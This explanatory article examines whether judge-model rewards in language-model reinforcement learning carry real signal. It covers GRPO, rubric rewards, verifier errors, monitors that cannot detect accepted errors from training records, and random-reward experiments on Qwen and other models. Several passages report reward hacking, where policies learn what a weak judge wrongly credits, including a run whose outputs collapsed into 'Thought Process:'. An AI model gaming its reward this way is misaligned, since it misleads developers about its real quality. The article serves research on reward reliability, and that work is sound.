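# How to tell whether a model-based training reward carries a real signal

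## What is a model-based reward, and what would make its gains an artefact?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text. Most then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, and a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable.

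In mathematics and programming, a short program can often compute the reward by comparing an answer with a key or running the code. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, and developers increasingly have a second model assign the score, which is called a model-based reward, or soft reward. Models often do better on tests after this training, but it is harder to show that they improved because the second model could tell good answers from bad ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in training rewards, reports that some models have improved even with random rewards.

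### The training loop

Reinforcement learning treats the model in training as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. One round goes like this:

1. The policy samples several responses to the same prompt. Each sampled response is a rollout.
2. A verifier, which may be a program or a model, gives every rollout a number.
3. The training algorithm converts each number into an advantage, a signed weight that is positive if the rollout scored above the average of its group and negative if it scored below.
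4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

The changed policy then answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps.

Microsoft AI (2026) describes the loop at industrial scale in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1. The policy first samples 16 rollouts for a problem. If between 5% and 80% of them earn a positive reward, it goes on to a full group of 128; otherwise the system discards the problem. A second filter keeps only problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80% in the full group, because a group with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers leaves little to compare. Depending on the task, the reward typically comes from running code, an AI judge with a written prompt, or a trained reward model.

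Microsoft AI built its training objective on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that scores each rollout relative to the others for the same prompt. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose a judge gives four answers to a medical question the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.55. The squared distances from the mean average 0.0725, and the square root of that, about 0.27, is the standard deviation.

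| Answer | Judge's score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.30 | much more probable |
| B | 0.7 | +0.15 | +0.56 | somewhat more probable |
| C | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.56 | somewhat less probable |
| D | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.30 | much less probable |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Dividing by three, as some software does, gives a standard deviation of 0.31 and advantages of ±1.13 and ±0.48. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that the estimate depends on this convention, the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards.

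In its simplest form the update then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives response yᵢ to prompt x, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The update raises the probability of answer A with a weight of 1.30 and lowers the probability of answer D with the same weight. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update reinforces a wrong sentence in answer A with the same weight as the right ones. Practical versions of GRPO add clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability.

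This formula uses only the differences between scores within a group, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales them. Scores of 0.59, 0.57, 0.54 and 0.52 would yield the same four advantages as the scores in the table, although a judge that returned them would have barely distinguished between the answers. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Any spread in the scores, whatever its source, produces advantages of the usual size. If the same four scores were assigned to the answers in a different order, the same four advantages would go to different texts, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the change. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

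### Where the score comes from

The simplest verifiers are programs. An exact-match checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a key. A unit test runs the model's code on inputs with known correct outputs. A proof checker, such as Lean, tests whether a formal proof establishes the stated theorem. All of these are deterministic anchors, meaning that they apply a fixed rule and always give the same response the same score. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

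A deterministic check can still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi point out that "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, yet a checker that compares strings may reject one of them. But anyone can read the rule, rerun it and find the mistake.

Other verifiers are language models. Developers make a reward model by retraining a language model to output a number, usually using many pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of making chat models helpful, relies on these scores. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) criticise them as opaque because a single number doesn't show why one answer beat another. An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that needs no retraining, only a written instruction, such as to rate an answer from 1 to 10.

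A rubric splits that instruction into separate criteria. Shan and Shao trace the idea to constitutional AI, a method from 2022 in which a model gives feedback on answers under a fixed list of written principles. The principles in a constitution apply to every prompt, whereas a rubric can belong to a single one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, working from a reference answer. Each criterion carried a label and a weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.9 for a "Pitfall" that the answer should avoid. A judge model decided yes or no on each, and the reward was the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

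r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

with cⱼ equal to 1 if the response satisfies criterion j and 0 if it does not. Take a rubric with one essential item, one important item and one pitfall. An answer that covers the essential point and avoids the pitfall but misses the important item earns (1.0 + 0.9) / (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.73. In another version, which gave the best results overall, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one rating from 1 to 10.

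Exact match fits the same formula. As Gunjal and colleagues observe, it is a rubric with a single criterion, "agrees with the key". Whatever its form, a reward is model-based if a model rather than a rule decides whether a criterion is met. When Microsoft AI trained its model on science and mathematics problems, it always had a reference answer or a set of test cases, but for some problems an AI judge decided whether the model's answer agreed with the reference. That reward is model-based too, though the judge has much less discretion when comparing an answer with a reference than when rating an essay.

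### Why developers let a model do the scoring

Model-based rewards are used mainly because there is no alternative for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that deterministic checks are useful only when there is a ground truth to check against, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) says that no such checks exist for open-ended medical and scientific questions. A good reply to a patient has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common.

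Model-based scores can be useful even where a checker is available. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, whose HERO method combines the two kinds of reward, argue that all-or-nothing checks give too little credit to answers that are partly right or right in an unexpected form. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that requires the answer to consist of three bullet points, name Paris and avoid the word "travel". A response that meets two of these demands scores zero under a strict check and 2/3 under a checklist. In GRPO, if every rollout in a group fails the strict check, all the advantages are zero, but a checklist can still rank the failures. However, training then rewards incomplete answers, and the quality of the ranking depends on the judge.

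Solid evidence shows that models can learn from such scores. Dash and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using only a model's checklist verdicts as the reward, then measured them on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. IFEval scores rose by up to 11.1 points. The training reward did not use the test's grading rules, so the trained models could not have learned those rules' quirks from it.

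### Three claims inside one reported gain

Most reported gains rest on less. *RubricHub* (2026) describes a model built from Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model, with rubric scores serving first to select examples for fine-tuning and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. It reached 69.3 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 67.2. A reader can take a result like this to support any of three claims:

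1. The score went up. The logs of the run and the test settle this.
2. The model got better. Its answers improved by the standard that the score is meant to stand for, so that a careful physician, say, would prefer the new advice to the old.
3. The model got better because of the information in the reward. A run that was identical except that its scores carried no information about the quality of the answers would not have produced the same improvement.

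A score can rise without any improvement in the model, and this can happen with rewards other than judges. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about rewards computed by programs, mentions one that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A model can also improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward's content. The *RubricHub* comparison with GPT-5 cannot rule that out, because the two models differ in almost everything, not only the reward. Its other headline figure, a lead of 22.6 points over the official instruction-tuned version of the same base model, has a similar weakness because the two versions were trained differently from start to finish.

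Gunjal and colleagues made a tighter comparison. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model with the same algorithm, 16 rollouts per prompt and the same judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and varied how the judge produced its score. The best rubric version beat a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller GPQA gain is better evidence that the model improved, because those questions have an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so answers could score higher there just by having features it had rewarded during training.

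In the same experiment, a fixed list of generic criteria applied to every prompt did worse than criteria written for each question, although the optimiser and the judge were the same. This suggests that the content of the rubrics mattered. It is unclear how much of the improvement over the untrained model depended on that content, because every reward in the comparison carried some information about the answers, so there is no baseline for what the optimiser would have achieved without any.

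The claim that the information in the reward caused the gain can fail in three ways:

- The optimiser can produce the gain on its own, when repeated sampling and updating strengthens useful habits that the model already had, whatever the scores were; this is an optimiser artefact.
- The measurement can mislead, because the test is small or because chance differences between training runs are larger than the apparent effect of the reward, as *Why2Speak* (2026) found when comparing its own reward designs.
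- The policy can game the judge by learning what the judge credits in error, as happened when Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained against a weak judge whose scores kept rising while those of a panel of three stronger judges levelled off.

A larger test and several training runs with different seeds (the random starting values that make otherwise identical runs differ) expose a measurement error, and a better judge or an answer key can expose gaming. Neither of these ordinary checks detects an optimiser artefact, because the model really does score higher on a sound test in every run. Researchers can detect it only by retraining the model with the same optimiser and the information removed from the reward.

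## Why can a rising reward not vouch for itself?

A rising average reward doesn't show whether the model's answers have improved or, if they have, whether the information in the reward caused the improvement. The curve could look the same if the verifier were rewarding mistakes. The curve is still tempting to rely on because every run already logs it, whereas retraining the model on a reward without information takes as much compute as the original run.

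### What the training record leaves open

The doubt about quality is what statisticians call an identification problem, meaning that the data fit several incompatible states of the world equally well. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states the problem mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the paper, a verifier returns 1 for a response it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. Each response is also either correct or incorrect, but the training procedure never has access to that information.

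The responses to a prompt then fall into three groups: correct responses, which the verifier accepts; wrong responses that it also accepts; and responses that it rejects. If p is the probability that the policy produces an accepted response, and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, then the average reward is p and the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the average reward rises by 0.3, but the probability of a correct response falls from 0.40 to 0.32. In one of the paper's experiments, a small language model ended up with 99.4% of its answers accepted and 2.2% correct.

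A single prompt with two accepted answers is enough to show why the reward cannot reveal this. Answers A and B pass the verifier and answer C fails. Before training, the policy gives A with probability 0.10, B with 0.70 and C with 0.20, so the average reward is 0.80. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and that a higher number makes the answer more probable. The direction that raises the average reward fastest changes each number by the answer's probability times the difference between its own reward and the average:

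- A: 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02
- B: 0.70 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.14
- C: 0.20 × (0 − 0.80) = −0.16

A step of size 10 in this direction multiplies the three probabilities by e^0.2, e^1.4 and e^−1.6, or about 1.22, 4.06 and 0.20. After rescaling so that they add up to one, they are 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01, and the average reward has risen to 0.99. B has gained at A's expense, although both earn the same reward, only because it was more probable to begin with. The truth about A and B appears nowhere in the calculation, yet it decides whether the update did good or harm:

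| Which accepted answers are correct | Average reward | Probability of a correct answer | Probability of an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0 → 0 |
| Only B | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.70 → 0.95 | 0.10 → 0.04 |
| Only A | 0.80 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.70 → 0.95 |

Moya and colleagues prove the general case by comparing two runs that share a starting model, a verifier and all random choices, and differ only in which accepted responses are truly correct. Each run's record contains every prompt, response, score, parameter and gradient. Both runs pick the same first prompt and sample the same response. The verifier gives that response the same score in both runs, so both make the same update. By the same reasoning, if the records agree after n steps, they also agree after n + 1, so they always agree. Averaged over the random choices, the record therefore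 has the same probability distribution whichever accepted responses are correct.

Nobody can therefore reliably detect accepted errors from the record alone. A monitor that uses only the record will raise an alarm exactly as often when every accepted response is correct as when some are wrong, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted responses are errors does not help a monitor identify which ones. For any world in which the policy produces both correct responses and accepted errors, there is a second world in which every correct response is an error and every accepted error is correct. The second world also contains errors, and it generates the same record. A monitor therefore makes the same prediction about a given accepted response in both worlds, and that prediction is right in exactly one of them. The monitor's error probabilities in the two worlds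 add up to 1, so its error probability is at least 1/2 in at least one of them.

To make errors rarer without finding them, a developer would have to change the update so that it lowers the probability of accepted errors but not of correct responses. In the example, if only B is correct, the change must make A less probable but not B. If only A is correct, it must do the reverse. A method that uses only the record makes the same change in both cases, so it cannot guarantee success in both.

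The limit also applies to a common safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model. This divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, which is usually the model it started as. Keeping it small does limit the damage, since a divergence of 0.02 caps the change in the probability of accepted errors at 10 percentage points. But the penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones. In the example, it would limit the growth of B, which helps if only A is correct and hurts if only B is.

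A theorem by Skalse and colleagues (2022), restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), addresses whether a proxy reward and the true reward can disagree. On a sufficiently large set of policies, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other, unless the two are equivalent or one of them ranks all policies equally. On a finite set of policies, safe proxies do exist. The theorem concerns whether such a disagreement exists anywhere in the space of policies. Moya and colleagues show that when one occurs during training, the training record may not show it.

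### What the result assumes and what escapes it

The proofs hold the verifier and the mix of prompts fixed. They also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Without this assumption, the record would still not show whether the reward carries a real signal, because dropping it adds possible worlds and removes none. The side-by-side argument also applies to scores that aren't pass-or-fail, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 10, because it requires only that the score depend on the prompt, the response and chance, and never on the hidden truth.

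The theorem depends on the assumption that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the scores. This is rarely true, and one can fairly object that the theorem treats every labelling of the accepted responses as possible, including absurd ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:", which the judge credited as a good answer. The scores alone can't rule out that it is one. Anyone who reads ten outputs can tell that it isn't, but only because they understand the task. Moya and colleagues accept that a monitor may well succeed on a particular task, since knowledge of what the task requires can exclude the alternatives on which their proofs depend. Their result is best read as a claim that the missing information has to come from outside the scores.

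Epidemiologists know the same shortage from diseases for which no perfect test exists. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, write the share of positive tests as

P(positive) = Se × Π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − Π)

where Π is the share of animals with the disease, Se the probability that the test catches a sick animal, and Sp the probability that it clears a healthy one. If 15 of 50 animals test positive, the data supply one number, 0.30, for three unknowns. Even if the test catches every case, the result fits a perfect test and 30% disease. It also fits 20% disease and a test that wrongly flags one healthy animal in eight, or no disease at all and a test that flags 30% of healthy animals. With "the judge accepts" in place of "tests positive", this is the position of a developer who has only the reward curve.

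One remedy is a prior, which is information from elsewhere about the likely values of the unknowns. Lewis and Torgerson insist on a robust justification for it, since it can strongly influence the result. For a training reward, the prior might come from earlier experience of which errors this judge makes. But it can go out of date, because a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested, and training changes the population of answers. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a stronger one.

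Another option is to use several independent tests. Three such tests on one population yield seven independent counts, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. But tests that share a biological basis make the same mistakes, and each such correlation adds an unknown. Panels of language-model judges also have strongly correlated errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

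A few trustworthy labels are better evidence than a rising reward. If an expert checks 50 accepted answers drawn at random and finds ten wrong, the share of all accepted answers that are wrong is probably between 11% and 33%. Moya and colleagues use labels of this kind to steer training away from accepted errors. The source of the labels matters. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) trained a policy with GRPO against a frozen reward model, and the model's score climbed while the reward measured by running the programs fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the reward model on a 10% stream of executed results, the policy retained six times as much executed reward as with the frozen model. The same number of new labels from an LLM judge helped less.

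### What a gain is evidence for

Suppose that an independent test with an answer key shows a real improvement. That settles the doubt about quality. To conclude that the reward was informative, one also has to consider how probable the improvement would have been without an informative reward. The law of likelihood, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets it out, makes this exact. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the one than under the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Here the ratio is

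P(gain | informative reward) / P(gain | uninformative reward)

The same reasoning applies to the result of Moya and colleagues. The training record is equally probable under any two compatible truths, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record supports neither. A held-out gain can be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on the model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that certain Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the reward is random, while Llama and OLMo models often do not. The invented numbers below show how this affects the argument when a model gains at least ten points on a held-out test.

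| Invented numbers | Model that improves under any reward | Model that improves only under an informative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the gain if the reward is informative | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the gain if it is uninformative | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 20 |
| Probability that the reward is informative, for someone who began at 50% | 54% | 95% |
| The same, for someone who began at 20% | 23% | 83% |

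The two gains are the same size and equally real, but one is very weak evidence that the reward is informative and the other is very strong evidence. On these numbers, the easily improved model would provide stronger evidence if it failed to improve. The absence of a gain has a probability of 0.05 under an informative reward and 0.20 under an uninformative one, which is four-to-one evidence against the reward. A gain on that model can still be good evidence for a reward if it is much larger than an uninformative reward usually produces, but that baseline has to be measured. Shao and colleagues recommend testing proposed rewards on several model families, not only on Qwen.

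The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law of likelihood, but its methods lead to the same conclusion here. If a result turns up in 80% of runs with an uninformative reward, a significance test would not reject the hypothesis that the reward was uninformative. Ian Hacking, the philosopher after whom *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) names the law, later noted that ratios from different applications are not on a common scale, so a 20 in one experiment need not be as strong evidence as a 20 in another. This is a reason not to rank rewards from different papers by their ratios, but a ratio close to 1 is still weak evidence.

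A more practical difficulty is that "informative" and "uninformative" are both vague. An informative judge may be nearly perfect or barely better than chance, and each version predicts a different gain. Strict likelihoodists admit only hypotheses that give every outcome a definite probability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "the chance of heads is precisely .65" qualifies and "greater than .65" does not. A control run makes the ratio's denominator definite, because "each score was a coin flip, with this model and this optimiser" is a precise hypothesis and repeated runs show what gains it leads to. The resulting ratio is evidence only against coin-flip scoring. If a reward for length alone would produce the same gain half the time, the ratio of 20 in the table drops to 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2, when length is the alternative.

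The probability can also be low even when the ratio is high. Lewis and Torgerson describe a blood test for tuberculosis in cattle that is positive for 90.9% of infected animals and 3.5% of healthy ones, a ratio of 26. On a farm where about 1% of the cattle have the disease, an animal that tests positive has only a 20% chance of being infected. We should be similarly cautious about a gain under a new judge if judges have usually done badly on that kind of task.

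### Rule-based checks have accepted errors too

A defender of model-based rewards can argue, largely correctly, that unit tests and answer keys also let errors through, that developers train on them anyway, and that an independent held-out test supplies whatever the training record lacks. Moya and colleagues wrote their theorem with automated checks of code and mathematics in mind, and Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. Error rates can differ greatly, though. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

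The best support for the reply comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained a small coding model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks, with five seeds per arm. One arm was rewarded using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using a separate set of about a hundred per task. Everything else was identical, and Zhang used the larger set to score both arms on held-out tasks. The arm with the original, leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward in training, but on held-out tasks the two arms finished 0.20 points apart, well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had fixed in advance.

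Someone who saw only the two reward curves would have thought the leaky arm clearly better. The held-out test corrected this, as the reply predicts. Some of the accepted errors behind the difference were real. An audit of all 2,821 programs that earned a reward but failed the larger test set found that about 48% were wrong, while the rest failed for other reasons, such as defects in the larger set. When a wrong program and a right one both passed, they received the same reward, so the update had no basis for preferring the right one. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, the larger set rejected every program that passed. Zhang also found that running samples from the untrained model through both sets of tests before training predicted which tasks would leak. This check takes little compute.

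The reply therefore answers the identification problem, provided the held-out evaluation is independent. For code, writing more tests is easy, but for medical advice or essays the evaluator is often another language model, which may miss the same errors as the judge that gave the reward. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction and point out that, without a trusted reference, errors that an independent check would have caught go undetected.

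A held-out test is less useful for showing what caused a gain. Both of Zhang's arms improved on the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on held-out tasks from the same collection. The two arms may have scored similarly because the leaks did little harm, or because a gain of this size depended little on the exact content of either reward. Both arms trained on an informative reward, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations, however good the held-out test is.

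## What happened when models were trained on random rewards?

In 2025, Shao and colleagues used uninformative, random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 70.8%, almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, which raised accuracy to 78.5%.

### Six rewards for one model

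Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, mostly on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 problems, and the algorithm made eight updates from these 1,024 responses. They used no KL penalty, and every reward was 0 or 1. Between runs, they changed the rule for awarding the 1 and, for two of the rewards, the training problems.

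| Reward | A response earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 in points, May 2025 release | Gain in points, June 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | its answer matched the key | 24.6 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| One-shot | its answer matched the key, with one problem as the whole training set | 21.4 | 26.0 |
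| Incorrect labels | its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer, on problems where that answer was wrong | 21.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | a simulated coin came up heads | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| Format | it contained a non-empty box for the final answer | 19.8 | 13.8 |

The May figures come from *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the paper. When Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026, they kept 21.4 and 29.1 as the headline figures and dropped the other gains from the abstract. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same two numbers.

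The main result therefore held after revision, but the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Between May and June 2025, the gain from random rewards rose by 5.6 points and the gain from format rewards fell by 6.0, which reversed their order. The format result also depends on when training stops, since that run scored 71.4% after 150 steps and about 63% after 300.

Only the random reward is independent of what the model writes. Even the incorrect labels carry some information, and Shao and colleagues suggest two ways they could help. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they may reward reasoning that is mostly sound. A response also has to state an answer that the checker can extract, so the reward is partly for format.

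The model still gained 15 to 20 points when each response's chance of earning a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5, though at different speeds. With a chance of 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain any reward, or roughly one group per step. In such a group, the rewarded response has an advantage of +3.87 and each of the other fifteen has −0.26, while the remaining groups contribute nothing. When the chance was zero, the model did not change at all, as the GRPO formula predicts.

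### Newer problems and other models

The gains shrank on problems that the model could not have seen. Shao and colleagues used the 30 problems from each of two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, rewards for correct answers added 15.3 points, format rewards added 10.3, and random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers added 10.2 each. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than all the models in the study, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The researchers suspect that the newer problems are less similar to what the model learned in pre-training. Another possible explanation is that the older problems were in its training data. With so few problems, differences of less than about 2 points may be due to chance.

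Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Under spurious rewards they stayed roughly flat, although one lost accuracy under both the format and the incorrect reward. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Models already trained with reinforcement learning hardly improved under any reward, including the correct one, probably because the earlier training had already produced the easy gains.

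Later work has found a similar division between models. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), the newer Qwen3-8B improved considerably when trained on incorrect rewards, while scores for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the Qwen2.5-Math-7B gain with only 100 mathematics prompts and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, accuracy barely rose on one mathematics test and fell on another.

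Random rewards can also do serious damage. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts. In 400 steps, its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only 2 or 3 points. With a broad set of 10,000 prompts, all three abilities collapsed. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

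### What the trained model did differently

Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain comes from its unusual tendency to write code when solving math problems. Before this training, 65.0% of its answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although it could not run it. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, then its supposed output, 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. The model got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28.0% of those without.

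Under most rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly and peaked at 95.6%. With correct rewards, it also jumped at first, but then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it did not learn from the spurious ones.

Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps. Their percentages for the random reward correspond to these counts:

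| Reasoning before → after | Problems | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code → language | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Language → code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Language → language | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Most of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched to code. The accuracy of its answers with code barely changed, from 60.9% before training to 61.7% after. This is elicitation, meaning that training made the model use an existing ability more often, in this case writing code. Accuracy on answers without code rose from 28% to 80%, but only 90 such answers remained after training, and they may have been for easier problems.

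To test whether code caused the gain or was only correlated with it, Shao and colleagues forced each answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, but its answers without code were right more often, and almost all of its gain from training came from switching from code to ordinary language.

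The researchers also withheld the reward from any response that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder tests. Code reasoning is therefore only part of the explanation. A reduction in repetition may be another part, because the model often repeated itself and rewarding it just for avoiding repetition also improved its accuracy.

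The starting score of 49.4% may be too low. Shao and colleagues found that putting meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%, only 2 points below its score after 300 steps of random rewards. Other irrelevant passages did not always help. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including Shao and colleagues' paper, with official or standardised evaluations and found that most of the papers had substantially under-reported them. A better prompt might therefore have produced some of the gain without any training.

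### Why the model's prior ability matters

A division between Qwen and other models describes the pattern without explaining it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, proposed that what matters is how well a model can already do the task. They measured this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n sampled attempts are correct, the estimate for that problem is

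pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves a problem in two of eight attempts is right 25% of the time, but its pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A high pass@k with a low first-attempt accuracy means that the model has an ability it doesn't use reliably.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, using mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and synthetic puzzles for the logic tests. The table shows some of their results as percent accuracy. Operation is a set of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge, BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles.

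| Model and test | Prior fit | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

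Model family can't fully explain the results, because random rewards raised Llama's score on Operation and lowered Qwen's on BBH. Contamination can't fully explain them either, because neither model showed any sign of having memorised the Operation puzzles. However, *Mirage or Method?* compares only two models, on tests that differ in many other ways. It also doesn't easily explain why random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, even though Qwen was a weak fit for that test. Contamination may still matter on MATH-500. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5 models improved steadily on newly generated calculations only when the rewards were correct.

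Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a tighter comparison within one model family in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully selected material had begun. They trained both on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. With responses from the earlier snapshot, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses from the later snapshot, the earlier one gained 2.9 and the later one 13.7. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference in gains must come from the snapshots themselves.

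These results also qualify the finding that OLMo2 does not benefit from random rewards. In one run, the later snapshot's score rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, though on synthetic arithmetic problems rather than MATH-500. The average gains show that such runs were exceptional, so a single training run can be badly misleading about the usual effect of random rewards.

### Two published methods on other models

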